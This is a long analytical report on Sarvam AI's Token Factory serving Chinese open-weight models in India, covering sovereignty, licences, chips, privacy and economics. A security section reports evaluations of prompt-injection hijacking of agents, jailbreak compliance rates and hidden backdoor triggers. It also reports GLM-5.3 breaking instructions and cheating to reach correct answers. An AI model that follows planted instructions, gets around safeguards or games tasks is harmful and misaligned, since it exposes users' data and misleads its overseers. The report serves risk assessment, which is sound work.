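| Serving software | The maker can change it at any time | Nobody can recall open-source copies, but Nvidia can end its support | Nobody can recall open-source copies, but Nvidia can end its support |
| Weights | The maker can withdraw them at once | Sarvam has a copy that DeepSeek can't recall | Sarvam owns them, and others have copies |
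| Retraining | The maker decides what it allows | Sarvam can train the weights further, without the original data | Sarvam can start again from its own data |
| Next version | The maker and its government decide | DeepSeek and Beijing decide | Sarvam decides, if it has the money and chips |
| After a complete cut-off | Nothing | A working model that falls behind | A working model that Sarvam can go on developing |

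The data centre is the layer India controls most, but owning one does little to end its dependence on other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The index found that countries building their own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly end up depending on another layer of American technology. About 70% of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. For India, Woodward and Rogoyski list dependence on foreign capital as well as foreign chips, and mention a supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates is financing.

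The software that serves the models is less of a worry because the main programs, including vLLM and SGLang, are open source and work with models from any country. Vultr, an American cloud company, publishes a command that starts Sarvam 105B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs using vLLM. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* includes a similar command for a DeepSeek model using SGLang. If the developers of either program stopped work, installed copies would keep running, and Indian engineers could maintain them.

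Sarvam has also used software that would be harder for it to maintain. NVIDIA attributes Sarvam's faster deployment to NVIDIA Cloud Functions, a managed service. If Token Factory relies on that service, both it and Sarvam 105B have the kind of external control loop Kumar warned about. Losing the service would probably slow deployment and require some hurried engineering, which is much less serious than losing the weights.

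### How far retraining reduces dependence

Sarvam can change DeepSeek's model as well as run it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of open-weight models, places such training along a "sovereignty spectrum". A developer repeatedly trains somebody else's weights on its own data. According to the report, after a few rounds it hardly matters who made the original weights.

This is plausible for skills such as applying Indian tax law, which Sarvam could teach a model from Indian documents. It is less convincing for habits the model learned early. The same report acknowledges recent evidence that some properties from the first and largest stage of training may resist later changes. DeepSeek would also keep publishing better models, and each time Sarvam would have to choose between keeping its own older branch and starting again from the new weights. Starting again would bring back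 the dependence that earlier rounds had reduced.

The company can retrain Sarvam 105B from scratch because it has the training data, the code and the people who used them. If its engineers find that the model learned something wrong from a batch of data, they can remove that batch and train again. That would be expensive, but Sarvam wouldn't have to ask anyone for the data.

Most countries settle for adapting other people's models because of the cost of training their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to national languages and needs costs single-digit millions of dollars. On current trends, they expect a single training run for a large frontier model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They think countries without frontier laboratories can realistically control inference, data and model adaptation, but can't train frontier models at the leaders'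 pace. Token Factory is within what they consider achievable, and Sarvam is attempting somewhat more with its trillion-parameter model.

Customers can buy the same protection against Sarvam. In *Custom models trained on your data*, Sarvam AI offers to train models further on infrastructure in India and give customers the resulting weights. A bank with those weights can move its model to another host. If it only calls DeepSeek through Token Factory, it depends on Sarvam to keep the model in the catalogue, and Sarvam has already removed several models.

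### What the licences allow

A host needs permission to sell access to a model as well as a copy of it. The Chinese version of DeepSeek's V4 model card puts both the weights and the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. FriendliAI's page lists the same licence for the August release of V4 Pro. Under these terms, a commercial host owes DeepSeek no fee, and the licence has no clause that lets DeepSeek cancel it later.

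Moonshot AI's licences have become much stricter. The only extra condition in the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, was that companies with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" in their product (Willison, 2026). The licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. That threshold is a twelfth of the old revenue figure, and the technology blog Interconnected calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

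A host above the threshold might have to pay Moonshot up to 30% of revenue, the share it is seeking in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. The bank's cached request to Kimi K3.1 Pro costs ₹5.70 on Token Factory, so Moonshot would get up to ₹1.71 at that rate. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights in early November for anyone to deploy, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If it kept the K3 terms and Sarvam's revenue is over the threshold, Sarvam needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell the model, and neither company appears to have announced one.

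Sarvam would have less control over a Kimi model offered under an agreement with Moonshot than it has over DeepSeek V4. The file would still run if Moonshot refused to renew the agreement, and Moonshot would have to go to court to stop Sarvam from selling access. But Sarvam has just raised money from HCLTech and Nvidia, so it would be unlikely to keep selling a model without a licence. India would still have a Kimi model for an emergency, but Sarvam's ordinary customers would probably have to switch to another model.

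Z.ai's and Alibaba's licences have been closer to DeepSeek's. In 2025 Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, the licence Sarvam uses. Neither licence requires a commercial host to pay a fee. But makers choose a licence for each version, so a host has to check the terms before adding GLM-5.3 or Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Who decides on the next version

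A maker can also stop publishing its models' weights or restrict their use. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6-Plus only through its API, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, according to the developer site BestHub. Alibaba has since published the weights of Qwen 3.8 27B, so it seems to keep some models' weights private and release others. That could leave Indian hosts with a steady supply of the smaller models.

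Beijing could make the same decision for all of the Chinese laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China already has export controls, and that it might restrict future models if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July 2026, after reports that the US might also restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, 179 founders and companies wrote to the government in protest. They argued that hosting published weights at home shouldn't trigger stricter security requirements unless a foreign party kept control, had remote access or could see the data. Sarvam relies on much the same distinction.

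Hugging Face, where most developers download these models, is an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site. The weights are easy to store. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and fits on a single hard drive. Running it is much harder, because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and it would take at least twenty of them just to hold the model. India could store every published open-weight model and still have too few GPUs to serve them to many people.

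A saved copy of a model also becomes outdated quickly. Moonshot published the weights of K3 in late July and those of K3.1 Pro a little over three months later. If all Chinese releases stopped today, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would summarise loan files as well next year as it does now, but Indian programmers would notice the loss much sooner because their competitors abroad would have newer models.

The fallback is already weaker than the best closed models in some fields. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July assessment in which British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which the evaluators ran with their safeguards off. A country that lost access to those models and had to defend its networks with Kimi would be at a disadvantage, though still far better off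 than a country with no model.

### Nvidia's chips and the C-DAC agreement

Running Sarvam's own model instead of DeepSeek does not make chips easier to buy, because both run on Nvidia GPUs, whose export the US government controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips and would have capped imports by most other countries. India was not among the eighteen. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the law behind the rule is still in force, and the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

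Chips are harder to withdraw than a model behind an API. Under a chip embargo, GPUs already in India would keep working, probably for several years, but Sarvam couldn't easily replace those that failed or add more as demand grew. It would also have to divide a fixed supply between serving customers and training its next model. Its ability to build a successor, Sarvam 105B's main advantage in the table, would therefore be one of the first things to suffer. The embargo wouldn't affect an Indian customer of a foreign API, because the supplier's chips are outside India.

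Sarvam's plans will make it more dependent on these imports. Kumar said in June that the company had launched India's first cluster of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, and was working towards tens of megawatts of computing by 2027. Twenty megawatts would power about 11,000 to 15,000 GPUs, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters.

DeepSeek is more exposed than Sarvam 105B to American restrictions on how chips are used. When the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal of the Biden rule, it also said it would warn the public about letting American AI chips be used to train or run Chinese models. The guidance that followed mainly covered training for weapons and military intelligence, not ordinary business uses such as processing a bank's loan files. But a future rule could forbid companies abroad from serving Chinese models on Nvidia chips. Sarvam would then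 almost certainly drop DeepSeek to keep its supply of GPUs.

Sarvam is addressing the hardware problem through an agreement with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the MeitY organisation that built India's PARAM supercomputers. In Sarvam AI's *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India's sovereign AI stack*, Raghavan calls hardware the "last gap" and says that "Sovereign AI is only as sovereign as the hardware it runs on." Sarvam's models and applications are to run on C-DAC's Rudra computing hardware, starting with customers in government and strategic sectors.

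The only finished step in the announcement is the memorandum of understanding that the two organisations have signed. Sarvam AI gives no date for a first deployment, no number of machines and no measurement of how fast Sarvam 105B runs on them. The announcement also does not mention moving Token Factory, or any of its Chinese models, off Nvidia's chips.

It also leaves open how much of the hardware is Indian. C-DAC designed the first Rudra servers, but their most important part, the processor, came from the American company Intel. Replacing Nvidia would take an Indian chip that can run large models at a reasonable speed, along with software comparable to what Nvidia has built over many years. Even then, a foreign factory would have to make the chip. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that even the United States and China still depend on other countries for advanced chipmaking, particularly Taiwan.

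## Whether Chinese models are safe to run on Indian servers

People who call the Chinese models in Token Factory unsafe can mean different things. Some fear that Indian data will reach China. Others expect the models to follow the Chinese government's position on subjects such as the India-China border. Others worry that a model will do something harmful, either because its developer designed it to or because an outsider has manipulated it. Hosting the models in India addresses the first concern well, but it does much less about the other two because it doesn't change the models' weights.

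### How data could leave a server in India

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can't send the bank's loan files to China by itself. It generates tokens by doing arithmetic on the prompt and the weights, which doesn't open a network connection. If Sarvam's firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except replies to customers, the company DeepSeek learns nothing about the prompts.

Data can still leak through the systems around the model, and tools are probably the most important of these. Sarvam AI lists tool calling as a feature of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model can write a request, such as a web search for a company's name, which the customer's own software carries out. Web addresses can contain data, so a model that someone had tricked could put a borrower's details in one. The bank decides which tools to connect, and a model that only summarises loan files needs none. Sarvam rejects images sent as web links,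 so its servers don't have to fetch them from addresses an attacker might control.

Customers' data could also leak through software. Most published weights now come in a format that holds only numbers, but some models come with code from their maker, which a careless host may run without reading. The serving software also has many components, any of which could contain a flaw or send data back to its developers. Stored data is another risk, because hosts keep logs to bill customers and find faults, and a prompt cache holds customers' text in another form. These weaknesses have little to do with where a model was trained, and a host that handles prompts badly would also leak those sent to Google's Gemma.

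### What Sarvam promises about data

Raghavan told Bloomberg that Token Factory ensures that Indian users' data stays in the country, Business Standard reported. Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 29 July, doesn't guarantee this. In it, the company writes that it processes and stores information in India and "may transfer it to other countries" where it and its service providers operate. This may be a legal precaution, and there is no sign that Sarvam sends prompts abroad.

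The terms on training are more awkward for Raghavan, given his complaint that Indians "double-pay" for foreign AI with their data. Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which has the same date, states that the company uses customers' prompts and outputs to train its own models unless they opt out. A developer who never changes that setting would therefore also give Sarvam both money and data. The data would go to an Indian company, which matters for Raghavan's argument about digital colonies, but not to a developer who does not want the prompts used for training.

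Sarvam's statements on this point are confusing. It put the rule under the heading "Default Policy: Opt-In", but the rule describes an opt-out. It then listed the material it may use as anonymous statistics, error logs and data that customers choose to contribute, which is much narrower than the rule. As of May, Sarvam was promising on its web page for developers, *Every API you need*, that API inputs were "never used for model training" and that it deleted data after processing by default. Either Sarvam changed its practice in July or the people who wrote the two documents did not coordinate.

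Under the July policy, Sarvam keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days after the customer's last access by default, though customers can change this period. OpenAI keeps its API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days by default and doesn't train on API customers' data unless they agree. So a developer on default settings gets no better privacy from Sarvam's policy than from OpenAI's, apart from the location of the servers. A developer should also check Sarvam's separate terms for API use, which take precedence over its general ones.

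The bank is in a stronger position because Sarvam's privacy policy doesn't cover content that the company processes for enterprise customers, and a signed agreement overrides the standard terms. The bank can insist that Sarvam not train on its data, retain it or send it abroad, and can sue in Bengaluru if Sarvam breaches the agreement. Uploading loan files without such an agreement would be unwise, because Sarvam states in its standard policy that it does not knowingly collect financial data and that its services don't need any.

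India's data protection law doesn't make Raghavan's assurance binding either. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination, so Sarvam's transfer clause appears lawful. Some regulators are stricter, such as the Reserve Bank of India, which requires payment companies to store payment data only in India.

The Act is stricter about consent. According to Sarvam's summary, people must consent through a clear affirmative action, and companies may not use pre-ticked boxes. Training on the prompts of everyone who hasn't opted out is hard to reconcile with this, at least when those prompts contain personal data. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, most of the Act's duties for companies begin only in May 2027, so a regulator may not examine the question for some time.

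### Reports of stolen prompts

Data can be stolen even from a host that intends to keep its promises. Sarvam lists two common security certifications, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, for which outside auditors check a company's procedures. These are worth having, but they don't rule out a break-in.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that stolen prompts are on sale for about $1,000 a terabyte. This is the most alarming evidence in the debate, but it is very hard to check because they don't name a market, a seller or a provider. They may be drawing on experience, since they describe how security teams buy stolen data to prepare test attacks on regulated companies. They also don't explain how the thieves got the prompts. If some came from customers' infected computers, moving the model to India would not have protected those prompts.

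The price is believable for unsorted text. A terabyte of English is roughly 250 billion tokens, so a day of the DeepSeek traffic that Sarvam reports would sell for less than $2,000. Most of it would be worthless to a criminal, but one working password to a bank's systems could be worth many times what the buyer paid.

The two writers also cite a Dragos report, which is no easier to trace because they don't give its title. The obvious candidate is the annual report that Dragos released in February 2026. But Dragos introduced that as a study of threats to industrial systems, such as a group that mapped control equipment across American infrastructure, so the writers may well mean a different report. Until someone identifies it, their warning is an informed one, but it doesn't show how often providers leak. They don't accuse Sarvam of leaking anything.

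### Whether the answers follow Beijing's line

China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and its laboratories train their models with that rule in mind. Some censorship is done by a separate filter that blocks answers in the maker's own app. A host that downloads the weights avoids this filter but still gets whatever the model learned in training.

In the best-known Indian example, from January 2025, users found that DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Arunachal Pradesh, the north-eastern state that China claims. They were using DeepSeek's own app, so the refusals could have come from the app's filter and don't show how the model's weights behave on Sarvam's servers.

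Better evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The pattern appeared in both English and Chinese. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes it as built into the model's behaviour, in which case hosting the models in India would not remove it.

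Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of the Kimi model that Sarvam sells, by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages. On average, its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, its English answers with only 7%, and its Spanish and Arabic answers with very few. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had since added questions and talking points.

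Kimi's low scores outside Chinese are mildly reassuring for India, but the test included no Indian language. A model can also have a low average score and still be strongly slanted on a few subjects, and the India-China border is likely to be one of them. For example, a model could answer questions about Chinese politics frankly in Spanish but describe Arunachal Pradesh as Chinese territory in Hindi.

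An Indian test would be cheap. It would need perhaps 1,000 questions on subjects such as the 2020 border clash, the Dalai Lama and Arunachal Pradesh, translated into ten languages. Answers of 1,500 tokens each would total 15 million tokens, which would cost ₹825 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at Sarvam's current price. Translators and graders would cost far more than that, but far less than a training run. Putting the same questions to Gemma and Sarvam 105B would show whether the Chinese models' answers were unusual.

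Further training can remove at least the obvious censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. Perplexity reported that the new model answered them freely and reasoned about as well as the original. This is good evidence that retraining can remove refusals, which are easy to spot. Omissions are harder to correct, because somebody first has to notice that a model's answer leaves out, for example, the Indian side of a dispute. A host that compresses the weights after retraining should test the model again, since compression can bring back some of the old behaviour.

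Sarvam did not tune the DeepSeek model it hosted in September, so customers should assume that any slant is still there. This hardly matters for the bank's loan files, but it matters a good deal for a news service or a school that wants a history tutor.

### Hijacked agents and weak safeguards

The bank has more reason to worry about hijacking. Suppose a borrower hides a line in a loan application instructing the model to email the whole file to an outside address. The model receives the bank's instructions and the borrower's text in one stream of tokens, and may follow the borrower's. If it does, and the bank has connected an email tool, the model will email the file even though the server is in India.

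CAISI tested this in 2025 by planting malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request to get past a model's safeguards. When it used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

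R1-0528 is from May 2025, and Sarvam doesn't sell it. A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, as a host would, and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. It never hijacked the model with publicly known attacks, even when it used the most effective of 31 for each situation. Attacks that CAISI's software invented and refined specifically for GLM-5.2 sometimes worked. The model resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

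GLM-5.2 was the Chinese model in Sarvam's August beta. Its record suggests that weak resistance to hijacking comes from how a laboratory trains a particular model and isn't a fixed feature of Chinese AI. But customers can't assume that the next version will do as well. Sarvam now sells GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, according to NIST. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that the model broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers in some of Irregular's tests. Sarvam recommends GLM-5.3 for coding and agents, where ignoring instructions in order to finish a job is a problem.

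Much of the other recent testing concerns how well a model can attack somebody else's computers:

- GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing code that exploits software flaws as the previous model, Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site.
- In the British and American test on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, and Kimi never reached the most serious level of attack on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The strongest models did so on about 20 of them.
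- DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Sarvam sells by arrangement, was about eight months behind the leading American models in overall ability in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

A model's skill at hacking is mainly a danger to other people, not to the bank that uses it, and the bank's own security team might want that skill. Refusing to host the model in India would do little to reduce the danger. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that anyone who downloads open weights can remove the safety controls. A criminal would do better to run his own copy, because using Token Factory would leave records with an Indian company.

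Critics also worry that a developer could plant a hidden trigger by training a model to behave normally until a particular cue appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a flaw in it. Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by reading the weights, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the cue. None of the evaluations described here reports a trigger in a Chinese model, but they were not designed to search for one. A trigger could do very little harm in a summary of a loan file, but a great deal through a coding agent with access to the bank's systems. An American laboratory, or one of its employees, could plant one just as easily.

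### How far to trust the evaluators

Most of these figures come from a centre within the US Commerce Department, which promotes American companies. When the centre published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." In India, that warning would apply to Claude as well as DeepSeek. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government".

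Its choice of questions reflects this. The slant study measures agreement with the Chinese government's talking points, so it can't show whether an American model favours Washington. The security comparisons also favour American products in one respect. In the GLM-5.2 tests of hijacking and safeguards, CAISI left on the extra filters that American companies run around their models, but it tested GLM without any. A host could add its own filters, and GLM might then do better.

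That objection helps Sarvam only if it has added such filters, and its page for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does not mention any. If it hasn't, the bare weights are close to what its customers get, and the comparison is fair. CAISI warns that the same model may behave differently on another company's service, especially in tests of security and safeguards. The centre also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, which did not support Lutnick's argument, so its measurements seem more trustworthy than the speeches about them.

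The other evaluators have interests too. Irregular sells security testing and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Japan's institute sells no models, but its government is an American ally and a rival of China. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, and testing the models that an Indian company sells to Indian banks would be an obvious job for it.

### What changes when the servers are in India

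The table compares DeepSeek's own API with a Chinese model on Sarvam's machines, and with Google's open-weight Gemma on the same machines.

| Risk | DeepSeek's own API | Chinese model at Sarvam | Gemma at Sarvam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker receives the prompts | Yes | No, unless a tool or faulty software sends them | No, unless a tool or faulty software sends them |
| The host keeps, trains on or loses the prompts | Depends on DeepSeek | Depends on Sarvam and the contract | Depends on Sarvam and the contract |
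| Political slant | In the weights and any filter | In the weights | Possible, but CAISI's questions would not detect an American slant |
| Hijacking through planted text | Yes | Yes, and some models resist better than others | Yes, though its resistance may differ |
| A hidden trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Criminals removing the safeguards | Possible with a downloaded copy | Possible with a downloaded copy | Possible with a downloaded copy |

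Running the models on Sarvam's servers makes a large difference to the first risk in the table. For the second, it replaces a Chinese company with an Indian one that customers can sue, which is useful but doesn't guarantee privacy. The last three risks also apply to American open-weight models, so a critic who objects to DeepSeek on those grounds should also object to Gemma or explain why Google deserves more trust. The evidence of a specifically Chinese problem is strongest for slant.

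The bank could deal with most of these risks by signing a contract, using a model with no tools and having a clerk check the summaries. A defence department that wanted an agent to write software for its networks would need much more, because a flaw in that code could cause problems for years and no test can rule out a hidden trigger. The department would have some reason to prefer Sarvam 105B, because Sarvam assembled the training data and can inspect it. It would still have to test that model, since a planted instruction can hijack an Indian model as easily as a Chinese one.

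## Whether selling foreign models funds or displaces Indian ones

A defence department can choose an Indian model only if somebody keeps paying to train one. Sarvam's founders predict that income from Token Factory will help pay for that training. The opposite prediction is that Sarvam's money, engineers and customers will gradually shift to foreign models, because reselling them is much easier than training its own. Sarvam's statement that it serves more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the best public indication of how much money is involved.

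### What 450 billion tokens a day could earn

The income depends mostly on what kind of tokens these are. The table applies the list prices in Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* to the whole volume. The first three rows are limits that no real service would reach. The last two assume that every request is like the bank's loan summary, with 100,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens.

| If the 450 billion tokens were | Income a day | Income a year |
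|---|---|---|
| All cached input | ₹0.11 million | ₹4 crore |
| All new input | ₹6.3 million | ₹230 crore |
| All output | ₹24.75 million | ₹903 crore |
| Loan summaries, 90% of the prompt cached | ₹1.2 million | ₹44 crore |
| Loan summaries, nothing cached | ₹6.7 million | ₹243 crore |

The highest figure is 220 times the lowest. The true figure is probably well below the highest, because people mostly use this model for tasks with much more input than output. According to HelixML's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), DeepSeek designed it for AI agents that take in a large prompt, add files and tool results over several turns, and generate much less new text. When NVIDIA tuned Sarvam 30B for voice agents, it assumed 3,584 tokens of input for every 128 of output.

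Agents also inflate token counts because they send the whole conversation again at every turn, according to the open-source serving project vLLM (2026). Suppose each of 20 turns adds 5,000 tokens. The session contains 100,000 tokens of text, but the host processes 1.05 million tokens of input, about 90% of which could come from the cache at ₹0.25 per million. A large daily volume can therefore bring in little money. But vLLM also found that cache hit rates vary "wildly" between sessions, so nobody outside Sarvam can assume 90%.

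Revenue also depends on the size of the customers. Three companies sending requests like the bank's, at the full rate Sarvam allows on its ₹49,999 Growth plan, would generate nearly all of the 450 billion tokens. Customers that large would normally ask for a volume discount, which Sarvam offers by arrangement. Sarvam hasn't said how much of the traffic comes from its own products, which bring in no token sales, or how much goes to the faster version of the model at nearly twice the price.

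Even the extra ₹44 crore in the modest loan-summary estimate would almost double Sarvam's annual revenue. Dhruvaraj reported in August that Sarvam's revenue was ₹45.1 crore in the financial year to March 2026, up from ₹1.5 crore the year before.

### How much of the income is profit

Sarvam has to pay for GPUs, electricity and engineers out of this income, and it hasn't published what they cost. H100 prices from the government's 2025 tender allow a rough estimate for the loan-summary case with caching. The lowest bid was ₹139 an hour, and the published market rate was ₹400.50. Income of ₹1.2 million a day would rent about 360 H100s at the lowest bid or 125 at the market rate.

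Reading the prompts would take few GPUs. HelixML reports that the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads, so each token takes about 16 billion operations. Reading 44 billion new input tokens a day would take about eight H100s at full speed, or 25 at a more realistic third of full speed. Writing the replies would take more. The service would produce about 102,000 output tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second per reply, nearly 1,300 replies would be in progress at once. If an eight-GPU server can write 100 replies at a time, Sarvam needs 13 servers, or 104 GPUs.

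With about 130 GPUs in total, Sarvam would make a healthy profit at the tender price and roughly none at the market price. The number of replies per server is a guess, and doubling it would make the service profitable at either price. But Sarvam needs spare machines for busy hours and must pay for them even when they are idle. It also uses newer chips than the H100, which cost more but can handle more work.

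Competition will tend to push any profit down. DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to host, so Sarvam can't charge much more than another Indian company that runs them equally well. Yotta, whose GPUs Sarvam rented to train its models, already sells a service called Shakti Studio that bills by tokens or GPU time. Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, reports that Yotta calls it "an AI Token Factory".

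Better software doesn't protect a host for long either. NVIDIA says its software has cut the cost per token of running DeepSeek V4 models on Blackwell chips to as little as a fifth of what it was, but it gives the same software to other hosts, including Together AI and Deep Infra. When every host's costs fall, customers get most of the benefit.

### What the next model will cost

After announcing its trillion-parameter model in July, Sarvam brought the schedule forward and aimed to finish within six months, according to AskFuzz, an automated news summary based on Business Standard and NDTV Profit. The summary is undated, but it covers the July conference and not the August funding, so the target is probably January or February 2027. Sarvam had not released the model by early December 2026.

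Sarvam AI hasn't published a budget for its new model, but the computing used to train its last models gives a rough idea of the cost. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of text. Sarvam 105B has about 10 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Sarvam AI trained it on 12 trillion tokens, so the main run took about 7 × 10²³ operations. If the new model has four times as many active parameters and is trained on twice as much text, its main run will take eight times as much computing.

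The six-month GPU rental for the earlier models cost ₹246.71 crore, including the public subsidy. Eight times that is almost ₹2,000 crore, or about $210 million at the exchange rate implied by HCLTech's investment. This estimate is probably too high, because the old bill also covered Sarvam 30B and the experiments, not all of those costs grow with the model, and newer chips do more work per rupee. Kumar would also call it too high, since he told Padmanabhan (2026), in *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*, that his company had shown that advanced models need far fewer resources than people assumed. But the estimate is still far below the billion dollars or more that Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier run to cost.

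Token income looks small beside any of these sums. A year of loan summaries would bring in ₹44 crore, or 2% of ₹2,000 crore, before subtracting the cost of the GPUs needed to serve them. If Sarvam served three trillion tokens a day, roughly Kumar's figure for the whole country, at the same mix and price, it would take in about ₹290 crore a year, or 15% of the ₹2,000 crore.

Investors, rather than sales of foreign models, are paying for Sarvam's next model. The company raised about $309 million (around ₹2,900 crore) between June and August. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) says the money will fund research on its next frontier model, for agents, coding and cybersecurity, as well as computing for its business customers. When Nvidia and three investment firms completed the round, Kumar said he was most excited by "our shot at building frontier-class AI", according to Entrepreneur India's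 *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026).

The claim that token sales pay for Indian models is therefore weak for this model now, but it is more plausible for the next round of funding. Investors valued Sarvam at more than 300 times its previous year's revenue, and they won't do that forever. A fast-growing token business would help Sarvam raise money even if it made little profit. But investors attracted by that business may want Sarvam to spend their money on expanding it.

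### Why a customer would choose Sarvam 105B

Selling both Sarvam 105B and foreign models does little harm if customers prefer them for different work. Foreign models could displace Sarvam 105B where they compete for the same work and the foreign model is better.

Sarvam 105B is the cheapest of the general-purpose models in the catalogue, but it has the smallest context window. Its independent test results are modest. In April it scored 18 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests, up from 8 for Sarvam-M, the company's Mistral-based model from a year earlier. In March LLM Stats' *Kimi K2.5 vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* (2026) put Sarvam 105B behind Moonshot AI's model on seven of eight benchmarks, and Sarvam now sells a much later Kimi model.

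The company's own results from March show a weakness in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects, Sarvam 105B scored 45%, while an older GLM model of about the same size and DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025 both scored 57.6%. Sarvam 105B beat both on Tau2, a test of completing long tasks with tools, and on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web. AskFuzz reports that Sarvam claimed in July to match GLM-5.2 on business tests such as tool use and consistency. All of these results predate the November upgrade, so an independent comparison of the upgrade with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be more useful.

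Sarvam should be most competitive in Indian languages. It built a test by translating 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, with each translation written in both its native script and Roman letters. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers, and Sarvam 105B won about 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but Sarvam designed the test, another language model judged the answers, and translated English prompts may not reflect what Indians actually ask. Sarvam also ran the test before DeepSeek released V4 in April, so the result can't show that Sarvam 105B beats the models now listed with it in the catalogue. Sarvam has published the questions, so anyone could run them on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

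Sarvam 105B has another advantage in these languages that the price list doesn't show. Sarvam AI designed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, to use fewer tokens per word in Indian scripts, especially for languages such as Odia and Santali. If DeepSeek needed twice as many tokens as Sarvam 105B for the same Odia document, reading it with DeepSeek would cost ₹28 for every ₹10 spent on Sarvam 105B, compared with ₹14 if both used the same number of tokens.

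In its August documentation, Sarvam AI divided the work along these lines, warning that the foreign models were "not tuned for Indian languages" and recommending them only for abilities its own models lacked. Under that division, Token Factory could bring in customers whom Sarvam 105B would never have won. But Sarvam now recommends GLM-5.3 for coding and agents, the same work its planned trillion-parameter model is meant to do. A lot of Indian office work is also in English, where Sarvam's models lose their language advantage.

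Usage figures would show whether customers follow this division, but Sarvam seems to have published none for Sarvam 105B alone. The closest figure is from June, when Sarvam reported 10 million API calls a day on its inference platform. That count isn't broken down by model, and the number of tokens per call can vary widely.

### What Sarvam gains when a customer switches

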